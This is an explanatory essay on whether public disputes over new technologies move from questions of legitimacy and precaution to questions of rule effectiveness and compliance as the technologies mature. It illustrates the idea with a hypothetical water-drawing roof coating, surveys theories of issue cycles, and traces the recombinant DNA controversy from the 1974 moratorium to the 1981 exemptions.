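# How public disputes over new technologies change as the technologies mature, from biotechnology to frontier AI

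## What is the claimed shift, and how would one recognise it?

Legislators, scientists, companies, campaigners and ordinary citizens have argued over new technologies, from factory machinery and nuclear power to genetically modified crops and, in recent years, artificial intelligence. The subject of the argument differs between technologies, and it can also change within the life of a single one. On one view, pieced together from several fields of research, people tend to ask early on whether anybody should build a technology at all, and who gave its builders the right to decide. Years later, when it is in daily use and a body of law covers it, they tend to ask whether the law works and whether a particular company has broken it.

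One can test the claimed shift on recombinant DNA (genetic material that biologists join together from different organisms, a technique of the early 1970s), genetically modified crops, nuclear power and several other technologies. Whether it also holds for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is an open question. The claim is a hypothesis, and it needs definitions first because it is easy to state so loosely that no history could contradict it.

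### Four kinds of dispute

Imagine a valley where a company sells a roof coating that draws drinking water out of the air. The townspeople like it, but the farmers downwind do not. Someone might object to it in any of four ways, each of which belongs to a different kind of dispute.

- Legitimacy dispute: a dispute over whether a technology should be developed at all, or over who has the right to decide. "The air over this valley belongs to everybody, and no company may decide on its own to drain it."
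- Precaution dispute: a dispute over whether to restrict a technology before anyone has established its harms. "Nobody knows what ten thousand of these roofs will do to the rain, so stop at a hundred until somebody does."
- Effectiveness dispute: a dispute over whether a rule or safeguard achieves its purpose. "A limit of 200 litres a day per roof does nothing for the farms while the town keeps adding roofs."
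- Compliance dispute: a dispute over whether a particular actor has obeyed an existing rule or commitment. "The company's own roofs on Mill Street have drawn 300 litres a day since March."

Disputes about effectiveness and compliance require a rule, or at least a public promise. Nobody can accuse the company of exceeding 200 litres before somebody has set that limit. Compliance disputes therefore almost inevitably appear after rules do, and finding them in that order is weak evidence of a shift. The more interesting part of the claim is that disputes about legitimacy and precaution become less prominent at the same time.

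The four-part sequence appears to have no single author. Its basic structure comes from management research on the "issue life cycle", the idea that a social concern passes through stages on its way into law. *Fad and Fashion in Shareholder Activism* (Graves, Rehbein and Waddock, 2001) summarises a model by the management scholar James Post, in which an issue begins as a gap between what the public expects of companies and what companies do, then becomes a political controversy, produces legislation and ends in litigation. The version in Lawrence and Weber's textbook, *Business and Public Issues*, ends with companies carrying out the changes that the law demands. Pro Bono Australia, a news site for the charity sector, describes a last phase in which somebody monitors the affected parties for compliance. These outlines cover business issues of every sort. They have no stage for precaution,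 and they do not separate whether a law works from whether companies obey it. Of the missing parts, precaution comes from environmental law and the philosophy of risk, frames from the sociology of public debate, and maturity from the sociology and ethics of technology.

*Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) describes part of this shift for AI, in a debate that began with broad principles such as transparency and fairness and has moved towards oversight and enforcement. This description summarises the academic literature and is not based on a count. The debate also starts at a different point from the claimed shift, because people who ask for fair algorithms have usually accepted that algorithms will be used.

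The life cycle itself is also an uncertain guide. Graves and colleagues wrote in 2001 that work on it was mostly conceptual, with a few case studies. They also cite research by Bigelow and others in which issues stop halfway, skip a stage because of a crisis, or recur. A model that allows for all of these paths is more realistic than a fixed sequence of stages, but it predicts less.

### Frames, and objections in disguise

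A frame is a shared understanding of what a debate is about, and it determines which arguments count as relevant. *Frames and comparators* (Torgersen and Schmidt, 2013), an essay on how debate over synthetic biology might develop, argues that people need a frame before they can disagree, and that without one they are indifferent. In its account, most technology debates are framed in terms of risk, ethics or economics. The choice of frame affects who counts as an expert and how governments regulate the technology. The debate over genetically modified crops was framed mostly in terms of risk, so scientists had to supply risk probabilities and European law required assessments in advance. In the stem cell debate the ethics frame prevailed, the experts consulted included ethicists and clergymen, and the measures included bans on some research.

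A frame limits what an objector can say and still get a hearing, though it leaves open who wins. This makes it harder to sort objections into kinds. Torgersen and Schmidt observe that concerns outside the dominant frame either drop out of sight or return in altered form. A farmer whose real complaint is that a seed company will control his harvest may have to talk about the spread of pollen instead. A researcher would correctly file his statement under precaution, because the four kinds describe what people say in public, which is weaker evidence of what they think.

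Frames also cut across the four kinds of dispute. People can contest a technology's legitimacy on ethical grounds (the status of the embryo) or on economic ones (who gets the money), so a change of frame is not enough to show the claimed shift. Torgersen and Schmidt describe how the frame for genetically modified crops widened as European institutions came to accept consumers' freedom of choice as a consideration, while risk stayed dominant. Their account of information technology looks more like the end of the sequence, since people take computers for granted and argue over particular applications and issues such as privacy. But they also report that the early resentment of computers passed quickly. A researcher who looked only at the present debate would see what the claim predicts, even though there was hardly any earlier dispute to shift from.

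### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

Precaution disputes draw on the precautionary principle, which holds that serious possible harm can justify restrictions before the evidence is conclusive. Prevention, by contrast, concerns dangers already known. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, notes that formulations of the precautionary principle range from very weak to very strong.

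The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two wordings that show the range from weaker to stronger precaution. The weaker one, from the Rio Declaration of a 1992 United Nations conference, states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The stronger one, from the 1998 Wingspread Conference of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists, calls for precautions even where science has not fully established cause and effect, and places the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity.

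Apply both to the roof coating. Under the Rio wording the company cannot defeat a limit merely by pointing out that nobody has proved any harm to the rain. Under the Wingspread wording it is the company that has to make the case for safety. Critics have an answer to each version, as *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* recounts. They call weak versions trivial, because nobody thinks precaution requires certainty. They call strong versions incoherent, because a precautionary rule can itself do harm and the principle would then forbid the rule. (If the valley bans the coating and the wells run dry, that is a harm too.)

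Philosophers have tried to make the idea exact. One candidate is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which option A yields 7 in one scenario and 6 in the other, while option B yields 15 and 5. Someone following maximin would pick A, because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5, and so give up 8 units in the good scenario to gain 1 in the bad. That looks absurd if the good scenario has a probability of 99 per cent. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions: reliable probabilities are unavailable, people care little for gains above the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic.

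Gardiner's conditions bear on the claimed shift because operating experience can change at least two of them. Twenty years of experience with the roofs would give the valley some probabilities and show which fears were realistic. A dispute about precaution can therefore end as uncertainty falls. A dispute about legitimacy can't be resolved this way, because rainfall data don't settle who owns the air. Anyone who counts the two kinds of dispute together, as is often convenient, should also keep separate figures.

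### What "mature" has to mean

The claim is that disputes change as technologies mature, so assessing it depends on how one measures maturity. One influential school of sociology, the social construction of technology, offers an answer that is unsuitable here. Klein and Kleinman explain in *The Social Construction of Technology* that, in this view, different groups see different things in the same artefact and negotiate over its design. Design work stops when the relevant groups accept that the artefact works for them, whether or not it objectively works.

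That account of how designs settle may well be right, but using it to define maturity makes the hypothesis circular. If a technology is mature once the groups that matter have stopped fighting over it, then "disputes over whether to have a technology fade as it matures" is true by definition, and no case could count against it.

Maturity here therefore means how far a technology is in routine use, technically stable and backed by operating experience, judged independently of the dispute about it. For the roof coating, one would count the coated roofs, the years since the last major change of formula, and the recorded hours of operation and failures. Brey (2017) draws a similar line between emerging and entrenched technologies. Ethicists can use data on existing products, uses and social impacts to study an entrenched technology, but they have only speculative data about the future for an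 emerging one. An outsider can check which kind of data is available without asking whether anyone objects to the technology.

Whether a case counts against the claimed shift can depend on how maturity is defined. Bogner and Torgersen (2018), in *Precaution, Responsible Innovation and Beyond*, write that the European conflict over genetically modified organisms "petrified" while other technologies became less controversial, despite what they describe as 30 years of safe use. If maturity is measured by experience with the technology, this case counts against the shift, because the dispute has not changed despite long use. The circular definition excludes the case, because it treats a technology as mature only once the dispute has changed.

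However, complete independence is hard to achieve. Bogner and Torgersen also report that public mobilisation and food retailers' reluctance halted the technology in Europe, so routine use there is low partly because of the dispute. A fair test would use operating experience from wherever the crops are grown and report adoption separately from technical stability.

### Fewer arguments, different arguments, different people

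The claimed shift is a change in the mix of arguments about a technology once it has matured on some independent measure. The dispute may also look different because people have stopped paying attention or because different people are taking part, but neither of these counts as the shift.

Falling attention is the easiest change to mistake for the claimed shift. Graves and colleagues counted 2,944 resolutions on social issues that shareholders put to American companies between 1988 and 1998. Resolutions on business in South Africa peaked at 116 in 1990, fell to 5 in 1995 and then disappeared, because apartheid had ended. Resolutions on animal rights also fell, from 13 in 1989 to one in 1998, but here the researchers suggest only that interest had waned. Environmental resolutions fell from 78 in 1991 to 28 in 1995 but recovered to 62 in 1997, so anyone who had declared that issue finished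 in 1995 would have been wrong.

A change of speakers can be just as misleading. Bogner (2013), in *How to manage technology controversies?*, says that controversies over fields such as nanotechnology and biomedicine now take place less in public than among expert panels and scientific communities. A researcher who reads newspapers for the early period and committee minutes for the late one will find a move from "should we?" to "how should we?", but her choice of documents may explain all of it. Members of the public who objected may still object among themselves. Using the same kinds of source for both periods avoids this problem.

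The mix of arguments remains, and here the share and the number of one kind of argument can change in opposite directions. A researcher collects every public claim about the roof coating in an early year and a later year, and sorts the claims by kind. The figures below are invented.

| | Early year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy or precaution | 60 | 100 |
| Effectiveness or compliance | 40 | 300 |
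| All claims | 100 | 400 |
| Share that is legitimacy or precaution | 60% | 25% |

The share of legitimacy and precaution claims falls from 60 to 25 per cent, but their number rises by two thirds, from 60 to 100. If the mix had stayed the same, there would have been 240 such claims among the 400. Growth in the whole debate therefore added 180, and the change in mix removed 140, for a net increase of 40. On the definition used here, the shift has occurred even though opposition has grown. A company spokesman who says that the argument has moved on to the rules can be right, and so can a campaigner who says that more people than ever are making the fundamental objection, provided that the claims come from different people.

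Studies of AI show why any report should give both counts and shares. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found that 28 company annual reports mentioned AI as a risk in 2020, or 2.8 per cent of those it examined, and 643 did in 2025, or 41.2 per cent. The number grew about 23-fold but the share only about fifteenfold, because the collection of reports had grown. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about harms from AI, accounts for such growth by looking for categories of harm that grow faster than the dataset as a whole. A category that grows only as fast as the dataset has more posts each year but the same share of the total. Neither study sorts claims into the four kinds of dispute, but both cover a debate growing so fast that raw counts of almost anything in it rise.

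### What would count against it

A convincing case for the shift would need an independent measure of maturity, a fixed set of sources, and a written rule for sorting claims. It would also need to show that as maturity rises, the share of claims about legitimacy and precaution falls and stays down. The clearest evidence against the shift would be a technology that matures while that share does not fall, as seems to have happened with genetically modified crops in Europe.

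Another is a dispute that runs in the reverse order. According to the OECD, civilian nuclear power began in the 1950s with enthusiasm and met a growing backlash after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. It cites a count of 409 reactors opened in the 32 years before Chernobyl and 194 connected in the three decades after. Reactor openings measure construction, which also depends on cost and electricity demand, so the figures are only indirect evidence of what people were arguing about. Still, if fundamental objections grew while engineers were gaining operating experience, the claimed order is wrong for nuclear power.

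Timing offers a further test. Suppose the valley passes its 200-litre limit when there are only 50 roofs, and within a year most of the arguments are about the limit. The mix has changed as the hypothesis predicts, but because of the law rather than maturity, since the coating is still new. Before crediting maturity, one would want to look at cases in which the rules came early and the technology matured late, or the reverse, and see which of the two the arguments followed.

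## Why would disputes change as a technology matures?

The mix of arguments about a technology could change for reasons other than long use and new law. The public could lose interest, the decision could pass from a legislature to an agency, or the industry could grow too large for anyone to close. Scholars have developed each of these ideas, but mostly to explain other things, such as why concern about the environment rises and falls or how car makers respond to criticism. Applying their theories to the four kinds of dispute usually requires an extra assumption, which is often the weakest part of the explanation.

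### Attention fades and institutions stay

The best-known theory of fading interest comes from the economist Anthony Downs. His *Up and down with ecology* (1972) argued that American public attention to a domestic problem tends to follow a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". At first the problem worries some experts, but the public ignores it. Then a dramatic event or some other cause alarms people, and they become euphorically confident that society can fix the problem quickly. In the third stage, they gradually realise what a solution would cost, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit millions of them. Cars, for example, cause smog but also give their owners mobility. Next, people become discouraged, avoid the subject or grow bored, and by then they are usually alarmed about another problem. In the last stage, attention stays low for a long time, with occasional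 revivals.

Governments set up agencies and programmes while public interest is high, and Downs held that these almost always persist after interest fades. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which was founded for the War on Poverty and kept operating after poverty was no longer a central public issue.

Suppose the valley with the water-drawing roofs has a dry summer, and its assembly creates a Roof Water Office. Two years later, the townspeople are worrying about a bridge. The office's inspectors, the company's lawyers and the farmers' union are still involved in the roof dispute, and they talk about litres per day because that is the office's business. The mix of arguments has changed, but only because most of the people who asked the larger question have stopped taking part. The same townspeople, interviewed at both times, might express identical opinions. Downs's cycle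 therefore explains an apparent shift in opinion better than a real one.

Downs offered no measurements, but Peters and Hogwood (1985) provided some in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*. They coded 2,071 organisational changes in the US federal government between March 1933 and July 1982. In each, an organisation was founded, abolished or replaced by another with a similar task. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas, including defence and welfare, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak than before it. Housing did not fit this pattern. It had 16 changes in the 1930s, a peak of 32 in the 1940s, and an average of about 16 per decade after that.

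They also compared these changes with opinion polls on the most important problem facing the country. The polls covered 12 policy areas. Government reorganisation peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of them, and a decade later in four, including the environment, Downs's own subject. So official activity can keep growing after public concern has peaked. However, these data only record what officials did, not what anyone was arguing about.

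Downs also didn't expect every problem to go through the cycle. The problems likely to do so hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are no longer exciting. The roof coating fits this description well. A technology that most people saw as a direct danger to themselves would not fit it, and Downs's theory gives little reason to expect them to get bored with it.

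### Competition for attention

Competition between problems plays a small part in Downs's account but is central to the theory of the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk. In *The rise and fall of social problems* (1988), they treated public attention as a scarce resource. Newspapers, legislatures and other arenas of public discussion each have a limited "carrying capacity", so problems and their promoters compete for places. A few problems reach what Hilgartner and Bosk called celebrity status. Professionals, activists and interest groups keep a larger number alive with moderate attention, and most stay on the margins.

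Competition for attention gives objectors a reason to change their arguments even when neither the technology nor anybody's opinion has changed. As *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* summarises the theory, advocates must present their claims dramatically and keep finding new ways to use current events, because audiences tire of repetition. A farmer who has already said nine times that the air belongs to everybody needs something new to get into the newspaper, such as a leaked meter reading from Mill Street.

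The demand for novelty would shift disputes from legitimacy to compliance, but Hilgartner and Bosk's theory doesn't imply that the shift must go that way. After five years of stories about meter readings, the old question of who owns the air might seem new again. They therefore expected successive waves of problem definitions, with no final one. Coverage of a technology can also collapse because of an election or a war, so falling attention doesn't necessarily mean that people are satisfied.

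### Decisions that move between venues

Critics of Downs complained that he left out the causes of his cycle and the way people define an issue. Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, tried to add both by connecting attention and framing to the policy venue, which is the body that decides an issue, such as an agency, a legislature or a court.

Policymaking in an agency usually involves few participants. For a new technology, these are mostly scientists and people from the industry, who seek consensus and change policy in small steps. Technical arguments are the most persuasive in this setting. A legislature also hears from consumer groups, citizen activists and environmentalists. Scientists have less authority there, and arguments about ethics or social effects often outweigh scientific evidence and cost-benefit calculations.

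People on each side know this and act on it. Nisbet and Huge borrow the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's idea that a conflict's outcome depends on how many people join it. The side that is winning in the present venue tries to keep others out by describing the issue in dry technical language, while the losing side looks for images and events that will draw more people in. In the valley, the company is content to discuss litres per square metre with the Roof Water Office. The farmers are losing there, so they take a photograph of an empty pond to the assembly and talk about stolen rain.

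When a dispute moves from an agency to a legislature, political correspondents take over the coverage from science and business correspondents. There are more political correspondents, editors give them more space, and a coming vote gives their story an ending. Reporters of all kinds find ethics hard to fit into news, partly because they want to appear impartial, so ethical arguments appear mainly on the opinion pages. When an issue reaches the legislature, the number of fundamental objections counted in newspapers may therefore rise partly because different journalists are writing and the opinion pages have begun to cover the subject.

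Legislators adopt a temporary solution, find that they can't handle the technical details, and delegate the issue back to an agency. The number of participants shrinks again, the specialist reporters return, and technical arguments regain their advantage. This lasts until a focusing event (a sudden, visible event such as an accident) draws new attention and participants and allows the losing side to reopen the issue.

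Nisbet and Huge's model is a cycle, which predicts that disputes move from legislatures to agencies and back again. Whether an observer reports the claimed shift or its opposite therefore depends on which part of the cycle they see. Nisbet and Huge describe earlier research on nuclear energy, tobacco and pesticides in which enthusiasm and friendly institutions came first, and opponents later broke up those institutions. Their own study of American newspaper coverage of plant biotechnology only partly confirmed this pattern, because the agencies kept control.

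The model has two gaps. First, it does not specify how long the cycle lasts, so a supporter can always say that the return is still to come. Its firmer prediction is that the arguments should change around the time the venue changes, whatever the age of the technology. Second, the only venues it compares are agencies and openly political bodies such as Congress and the White House. Many compliance disputes end up in court, where the rules limit participants and arguments differently, and the model offers little guidance on what happens there.

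### Too early to know, too late to stop

Industries also grow while people argue about them. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* sets out, and then qualifies, a dilemma that the British historian of science David Collingridge based on this fact. A technology is easiest to control early, while its design is still changing, but regulators don't yet know which controls to choose because its effects become evident only after people have deployed it widely and adjusted their behaviour to it. By the time experience supplies that knowledge, owners, workers and customers have an interest in keeping the technology as it is, and they resist controls.

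Collingridge's dilemma is about the power to control a technology, not what people say about it. It implies the claimed shift only if people mostly ask for what they might get. When 50 roofs are coated, a farmer can reasonably demand a ban. Once 20,000 are coated and the town has filled in its wells, a ban has no chance, so he demands a lower limit instead. Claims about legitimacy would then give way to claims about effectiveness.

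The same dilemma can also support the opposite conclusion. If knowledge of harm arrives late, so do the best-founded objections, and somebody who had no opinion about 50 roofs may want a ban when her own well runs dry. The dilemma is a good reason to expect early disputes to concern unknown harms and late ones to concern the difficulty and expense of changing the technology, but it doesn't establish whether late critics become more moderate or more radical.

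*Social Control of Technological Risks* also rejects the strongest form of the dilemma, which holds that control is never possible. A new technology may cause familiar harms, as when a new type of engine emits well-known pollutants, and regulators then know early what to measure. Advocates of pollution control often lose their first contests, but as the number of vehicles or factories grows, they can more easily show that the damage justifies a rule, and better control methods make the rule cheaper. In such cases a large, established industry is easier to regulate than a small, new one, which is the reverse of what Collingridge led people to expect.

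### How an industry's replies change

*Multi-dimensional struggles in the greening of industry* (Penna and Geels, 2012) presents the "dialectic issue lifecycle", a five-phase model of how critics put pressure on an industry and how the industry responds. The model gives the industry a more active role than Collingridge's dilemma, which treats it mainly as an obstacle. *Societal problems and industry reorientation* (Geels and Penna, 2015) elaborates the phases with ideas from research on social movements, public attention and corporate strategy.

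In the second phase, activists form organisations and stage protests, while new findings or shocks may attract wider attention. Politicians respond with gestures, such as a conference or a committee of inquiry. According to Geels and Penna, firms in the industry typically deny that the problem exists, stress doubts about its causes, insist that other problems are more urgent, or dismiss their critics as uninformed. They may also form an association to present a united front. When denial begins to damage their credibility, they admit the problem and pay for modest improvements, sometimes to argue that regulation is unnecessary.

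Binding policy arrives in the fourth phase. Geels and Penna explain that firms then oppose the policy and hinder its implementation, while also investing in new technology, partly to comply. Firms may stop acting together when one sees an advantage in moving first. In the fifth phase, new markets may appear, and the industry may make addressing the problem part of its mission. Geels and Penna consider this last change unlikely unless it also makes economic sense.

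On this account, the argument shifts from whether a problem exists to whether a standard is workable, and the firms' tactics cause much of that shift. The account also suggests that compliance disputes can arise because a company that has spent heavily on meeting a standard has a motive to report a competitor that ignores it. This explanation is missing from the other theories.

Disputes can begin long after a technology matures, which is a difficulty for the claimed shift. Geels and Penna studied car safety in the United States from 1900 to 1995. Penna and Geels (2015), in *Climate change and the slow reorientation of the American car industry (1979–2012)*, examined the same industry's response to a problem that arose after Americans had been driving for generations. The lifecycle, like Downs's cycle, therefore describes the course of a problem, and a single technology can have several problems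 that begin decades apart. If a mature technology can acquire a new dispute, with its own denial and alarm, then maturity alone predicts little, and the claimed shift holds only for the issues that arose when the technology was young.

### Experience and law

As a technology matures, disputes over it change most directly through operating experience, which can remove uncertainty. Suppose that people fear coated roofs will collapse under the weight of the water. If each roof has a probability *p* of collapsing in a given year, the probability of seeing no collapse in *n* roof-years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5 per cent when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. After 100 roof-years without a collapse, a rate of 3 in 100 per year is still plausible, but after 10,000, anything much above 3 in 10,000 is hard to believe. The calculation assumes that the roofs are alike and fail independently, but it shows how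 a precaution dispute can shrink through use alone. Experience can also confirm the fear, which ends the precaution dispute by establishing the harm.

The reasoning works less well for other kinds of harm. Rare disasters in complex systems leave few records to learn from, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that most people and even institutions running such systems never experience a severe one. A major redesign also changes how a system can fail, so part of the old record no longer applies. Some harms also depend on scale. Observing 100 roofs for a century yields 10,000 roof-years of data but reveals almost nothing about how 10,000 roofs at once would affect the rain.

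The sociologist Piotr Stankiewicz makes a deeper objection in *The role of risks and uncertainties in technological conflicts* (2009). He argues that attempts to reduce uncertainty also create new areas of ignorance. He draws on research into scientific ignorance, which holds that as science and technology give people more ways to intervene in the world, the consequences reach further and become harder to foresee. He adds that these conflicts are about social change, including who profits and what kind of society people want. Experience should therefore reduce precaution claims about measurable harms but leave most legitimacy claims unchanged.

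A new statute also changes the argument. Before the valley sets its limit, a farmer has to persuade a majority that the roofs are wrong. Afterwards, he only has to show that one roof drew 300 litres, and an inspector or a judge may have to listen. The law adds compliance and effectiveness claims without removing any others, so legitimacy claims can fall as a share of the total even if their number stays the same.

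Peters and Hogwood come closest to a general argument for why disputes would change. They write that people who first raise an issue must establish that it is a proper concern of government. Once a programme exists, this no longer has to be established. Later debates involve an agency with its own resources, employees who want to keep their jobs, and clients who often have a right to be consulted.

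But this is a narrower sense of legitimacy than the one at issue in a legitimacy dispute. The Roof Water Office settles whether the valley's government may get involved with roofs, which mainly weakens the company's case for being left alone. It leaves open whether anyone should coat a roof at all. A farmer who wants a ban can argue for one at every hearing the office holds, and the hearings may give him a better platform than he had before.

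### Telling the mechanisms apart

Several of these mechanisms can operate at once. If the law, the agency and the operating record all arrived within a few years of each other, researchers can't separate their effects using that case, even if the arguments changed exactly as claimed.

Accidents are more informative. If experience quieted the dispute, an accident should revive precaution claims roughly in proportion to what it reveals about the danger. If a change of venue quieted it, even a minor accident may be enough for the losing side to return to the legislature with the same fundamental objections. Where a detailed statute is in force, people may first ask who broke it. Many entries in the table are extrapolations, because most of the theories concern public problems in general.

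| Mechanism | Attention | Arguments | Participants | After an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-attention cycle | Rises sharply, then fades, but stays above its original level | Alarm gives way to talk of costs, then to routine agency business | The public leaves; officials, firms and organised groups stay | A brief revival, with institutions already in place to respond |
| Competition for attention | Depends on rival issues | Change when they become stale, in no fixed direction | Those who can supply drama and novelty gain ground | A large effect in a quiet week, a small one during an election |
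| Movement between venues | High in legislatures, low in agencies | Dramatic in legislatures, technical in agencies; fundamental objections return | Many in legislatures, few in agencies | The losing side tries to move the decision to the legislature |
| Collingridge's dilemma | No clear prediction | Unknown harms early; known harms and the cost of change later | Owners, workers and customers join the defence | Clearer knowledge of the harm, but strong resistance to a ban |
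| Dialectic issue lifecycle | Rises with protests and trigger events | Denial of the problem gives way to disputes over standards | Activists organise; a united industry later splits | Critics gain support; politicians respond, at first with gestures |
| Operating experience | Falls if the feared harms do not appear | Precaution claims about measurable harms decline; legitimacy claims remain | No clear prediction | Precaution claims return in proportion to what the accident reveals |
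| A new statute | Rises around alleged violations and court cases | Compliance and effectiveness claims appear soon after the law, at any level of maturity | Inspectors, lawyers and groups with a right to be consulted join | People ask who broke which rule, and whether the rule was adequate |

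## What happened to the dispute over recombinant DNA after 1974?

In a typical early recombinant DNA experiment, biologists cut open a plasmid (a small loop of bacterial DNA), spliced in a piece of DNA from another species and put the loop back into a bacterium. The bacterium then copied the foreign piece every time it divided.

Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, points out that the foreign DNA inserted into a bacterium was usually one gene or less, among thousands of the bacterium's own, so the result was still almost entirely the original organism. The worry was that a single extra gene might make a harmless bacterium dangerous. Biologists first reported the technique in 1972, the US government had rules for it by 1976, and thousands of laboratories were using it by 1983. Because the rules came several years before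 routine use, the case gives us some chance of separating the effects of the rules from the effects of experience with the technique.

### A pause and a scale of precautions

In June 1973, biologists at a scientific meeting in New Hampshire voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks of recombinant DNA. The academy appointed a committee under Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist whose group had pioneered the technique. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists throughout the world to voluntarily put off certain experiments until they had better assessed the hazards or found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to form an advisory committee to draw up guidelines, and called for an international conference.

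The dispute was more purely about precaution than most. Nobody had fallen ill, and the people who asked for the moratorium wanted to do the research and named the conditions for resuming it.

About 150 scientists from 15 countries met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records virtually unanimous agreement that every experiment must include adequate containment. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) set the rule that containment should increase with an experiment's estimated risk. Most research could resume on those terms, but a few experiments still had to wait, including any that used toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

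Containment had four levels. For minimal risk, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at the bench. For low risk, they also stopped sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, kept visitors out and used safety cabinets for work that might throw droplets into the air. For moderate risk, they wore gloves and kept the room's air pressure low so that air flowed in rather than out. High-risk laboratories had air locks, showers and equipment to sterilise waste.

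Besides physical precautions such as walls and air pressure, biologists could use bacteria that survive poorly outside the laboratory, together with plasmids or viruses that do not spread to other hosts. The statement described these biological barriers as the most significant way to limit the spread of recombinant DNA, and it allowed researchers to relax the physical precautions if they could document that the biological ones had improved.

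For example, copying random stretches of frog DNA in bacteria required a low-risk laboratory and the safest available bacterium. The same experiment with mouse DNA required a moderate-risk laboratory and a bacterium that had been shown not to thrive outside the laboratory, because the participants thought that the DNA of warm-blooded animals was more likely to contain hidden viruses harmful to people. They admitted that they were guessing, called the requirements interim, and expected them to become stricter or looser with experience.

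The rules initially became stricter when NIH guidelines replaced the Asilomar recommendations in the summer of 1976, according to the official notice, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. The guidelines defined four levels of physical containment, from P1 (an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory) to P4 (airtight cabinets that scientists reached into through glove ports). They also defined three levels of biological containment, based on K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. At the lowest, EK1, researchers used K-12 with approved plasmids or viruses. For EK2 and EK3, they had to cripple the strain further, for example by making it sensitive to sunlight and dependent on nutrients scarce in nature, and send NIH data on its survival. The guidelines specified the combination of levels required for each of many kinds of experiment.

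With this scale in place, someone who feared an experiment could argue that it belonged in P4 rather than P3. Such claims are hard to classify because they concern whether a safeguard is adequate, as effectiveness disputes do, but the harm is still hypothetical, as in disputes about precaution. If a researcher counted them all as effectiveness disputes, the claimed shift would appear to be well under way in 1976, when the technique was four years old. It seems better to count them as precaution until someone establishes the harm, since the scale changed the wording of the objection more than its content.

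### Cambridge and Congress

The dispute continued after the NIH issued its guidelines. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend their P3 and P4 experiments for six months. The council appointed a review board of a former mayor who owned a heating oil business, a community worker, a nurse, an engineer, a physician, a social worker and a professor of urban policy. According to Talbot, none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. The board heard more than 75 hours of testimony and in January 1977 recommended that the city allow the research under the NIH guidelines with a few additional restrictions. The council agreed the following month.

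Cambridge had two disputes at once, one about precaution and one about legitimacy. The council feared an accident, and the city claimed authority over experiments that federal officials and university scientists had already approved. The board largely accepted the scientists' view of the danger, but the city kept its authority. Other towns, along with New York State and Maryland, also made the guidelines mandatory.

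Critics were also loudly raising more fundamental objections at this time. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (Brandt, 2025), a history of the debates in the United States and West Germany, describes a forum at the National Academy of Sciences in March 1977 where protesters led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin took over the stage, chanting "We shall not be cloned". At the same meeting, scientists and environmentalists announced a coalition whose members, including two Nobel laureates, still wanted a worldwide ban on genetic engineering.

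Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977. According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1982), the proposals ranged from licensing laboratories to a total moratorium pending a risk assessment. Two major bills got through committee, one in each chamber, but neither reached the floor. Talbot attributes the failure to disagreement over the provisions. Scientists had also lobbied hard against the stricter bills, circulating new evidence that the research was safer than people had feared. The only major bill in the next Congress, introduced in 1980, would only have required laboratories outside the guidelines to notify the government of their work, and Congress did not act on it.

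Brandt dates the peak of the American controversy to 1976–77, just after NIH issued its rules. If rules alone shifted attention to effectiveness and compliance, the fundamental objections should have started to fade then. Nisbet and Huge's model of policy venues fits the timing better. The objections multiplied when the issue reached a city council and Congress, and technical arguments regained their advantage once the bills had failed and NIH was again the main decision-maker.

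### The rules loosen

In June 1977, experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that the K-12 strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. NIH, then directed by Donald S. Fredrickson, proposed weaker rules, mailed the 136-page proposal to more than 2,500 people and held a public hearing. The revision of December 1978 lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted those with the lowest potential hazard. According to a note to the National Library of Medicine's *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary on the exemption of E. coli*, the revision greatly eased the requirements for K-12 because scientists increasingly realised that the hazards they had feared were absent.

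In January 1980 NIH again lowered the requirements for some experiments with E. coli K-12 and let many researchers notify only their local biosafety committee. In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts from the guidelines altogether. Representatives of the local committees, which had to apply the rules, had requested the exemption.

The mouse experiment had therefore gone from requiring a moderate-risk laboratory and a specially weakened bacterium to having no federal requirements, unless it fell under one of the exceptions. A later edition of NIH's *Appendix C. Exemptions* merely recommends the lowest level of physical containment for exempt *E. coli* K-12 experiments.

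Johnson estimated that about 80 per cent of all recombinant DNA studies used the K-12 strain, which suggests that the July 1981 change exempted roughly that share of the research. The actual share could be lower, because some K-12 experiments were not exempt, or higher, because other hosts were exempt too.

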